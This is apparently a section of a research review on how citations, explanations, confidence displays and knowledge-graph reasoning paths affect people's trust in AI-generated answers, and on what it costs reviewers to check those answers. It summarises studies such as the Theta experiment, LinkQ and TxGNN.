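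References increased trust on average, and their validity made no measurable difference. The effect varied by topic and was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics, including government policy to fight inflation. References also led participants to click more and spend longer on the answers, so they encouraged some people to look more closely.

Ding and colleagues found that the relevance of citations affects trust. Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and replacing them with random ones reduced that gain by 0.27. The remaining gain of about 0.12 is probably too small to distinguish from zero, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09. These figures therefore don't clearly support the abstract's claim that trust increased even when the citations were random.

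People may find evidence that looks relevant harder to dismiss than a random link. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses which answers people preferred from AI systems that search the web. Preference had nearly the same association with citations that supported a claim (coefficient 0.29) as with citations that were irrelevant to it (0.27). The irrelevant citations included sources on related topics and sources that differed slightly from the claim. Citations that contradicted a claim were not significantly associated with preference.

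A poor reasoning path usually has this kind of surface relevance because it starts from something named in the question. For example, the path from Paris to France looks relevant to a question about France's currency but doesn't contain the answer. These studies tested web citations, so their figures may not apply to graph paths, but a path of true and familiar facts could well mislead readers in the same way.

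Showing the system's confidence doesn't necessarily help readers tell good answers from bad ones. Li and Aral's participants trusted answers less when they saw colours marking how certain the AI was, even when some of the colours marked high certainty. The confidence scores described in the previous section could similarly make readers more cautious about all answers.

### Explanations for wrong answers

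The experiment with Theta also tested explanations. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, in percent.

| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The high rates of agreement with wrong answers are not typical, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

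Explanations can still be worth having if the system is usually right. If the percentages in the table also held for a system that is right 90% of the time, people would answer correctly 62.7% of the time with no support, 69.2% with sources, 72.1% with an explanation and 74.2% with both. For an auditor, whose job is to find wrong answers, sources alone work best. People avoided 31.8% of Theta's mistakes with sources alone, compared with 23.1% with both sources and an explanation.

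A reasoning path resembles both an explanation, because each step leads to the next, and a source, because a reader can look up each triple. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger, but the path is more likely to work as a source if readers can open the evidence for each triple.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answer. For example, it answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

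The quality of the writing also affects trust. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), many participants preferred the worse of two answers when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Readers could similarly prefer a clean two-hop path to a more complete trail that shows dates and gaps.

### Readers with a graph in front of them

Few studies have tested how people read graph paths, and the existing ones are small. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) built LinkQ, a system that uses a language model to turn a question into a graph query. The user sees the query, an explanation of it, a diagram of its path and a table of its entities and relations.

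Fourteen people experienced with both knowledge graphs and language models tried it on Wikidata and on a cybersecurity graph. The researchers deliberately included questions the model got wrong. Even experts tended to trust the wrong results too much, particularly when the diagram matched their own idea of how to query the graph or when the written summary seemed plausible. Some made up reasons why an obviously wrong answer might be right.

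A diagram like this can show that a query is sensible, but not that the graph returned the right answer. The study had no comparison group without diagrams, so it can't measure how much the diagrams contributed to the misplaced trust.

A study of drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs, had more encouraging results. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) introduces TxGNN, which predicts which drugs might treat a disease. TxGNN uses a neural network trained on a medical knowledge graph, not a language model. A separate component displays paths that connect the drug to the disease through genes and other medical concepts.

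These paths show fairly well which links the predictions depend on. The component gives every link an importance score from 0 to 1. Keeping only the links that scored above 0.5, about 15% of the total, hardly changed the system's performance, which went from 0.890 to 0.886 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing those links instead lowered it to 0.628.

Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each judged whether 16 of TxGNN's predictions were correct, which gave 192 judgements. Their accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher when they saw the paths, though they also took longer.

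That is a large improvement, but 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so a person who accepted all of them would be right 75% of the time. Accuracy would also rise if the paths only made participants more willing to accept predictions. A better test of the paths is whether participants rejected the four wrong predictions, and only 48 of the 192 judgements concerned those. It is also unclear whether the result applies to people without medical training.

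### What review costs

In the experiment with Theta, participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they had sources but didn't open any. At that rate, checking the answers to 100 short factual questions like these each day would add about an hour and three-quarters of work.

The reasoning paths for a single answer can contain many triples to check. Think-on-Graph's three paths can contain up to nine. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports an average of 12 relevant paths for each proposed use of a drug in Hetionet, a biomedical graph. If each path had three hops and shared no triples with the others, a reviewer who spent one minute on each triple would need 36 minutes to check one proposal.

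The reviewer may not need to check every path. One sound path can be enough to support a factual answer, so it makes sense to start with the shortest one that fits the question. Showing that none of the paths supports the answer takes longer, because the reviewer has to find a fault in each one.

Unreadable identifiers make trails harder to check, but software can often replace them with names. LinkQ's table, for example, identifies Wikidata's code Q102427 as the Academy Award for Best Picture and adds a short description. Some Freebase entries have no name, so the software would have to display the facts linked to them instead.

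Plain-language summaries of graph queries are easier to read but can omit important details. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports that models often dropped explicit years when they summarised queries in one sentence. A reader might therefore approve a query for the prime minister of Pakistan without knowing whether it included the year 1999. Software could catch some of these omissions by checking that every number in the query also appears in the summary.

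A trail can't easily replace a reviewer's expertise. A reviewer has to know, for example, that Freebase's stadium relation covers both home and training grounds, or that Wikidata sometimes lists the foundry as a sculpture's "creator". LinkQ's less experienced users found little value in the query diagrams and preferred the chat alone. More experienced users studied the diagrams carefully but still sometimes trusted wrong answers.

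An organisation that relies on reviewers can test how well they find errors. It could change one triple in each of 20 trails, mix these with unaltered trails and count how many of the changes the reviewers find. If they find only eight, passing review is weaker evidence that a trail is correct than readers might assume.
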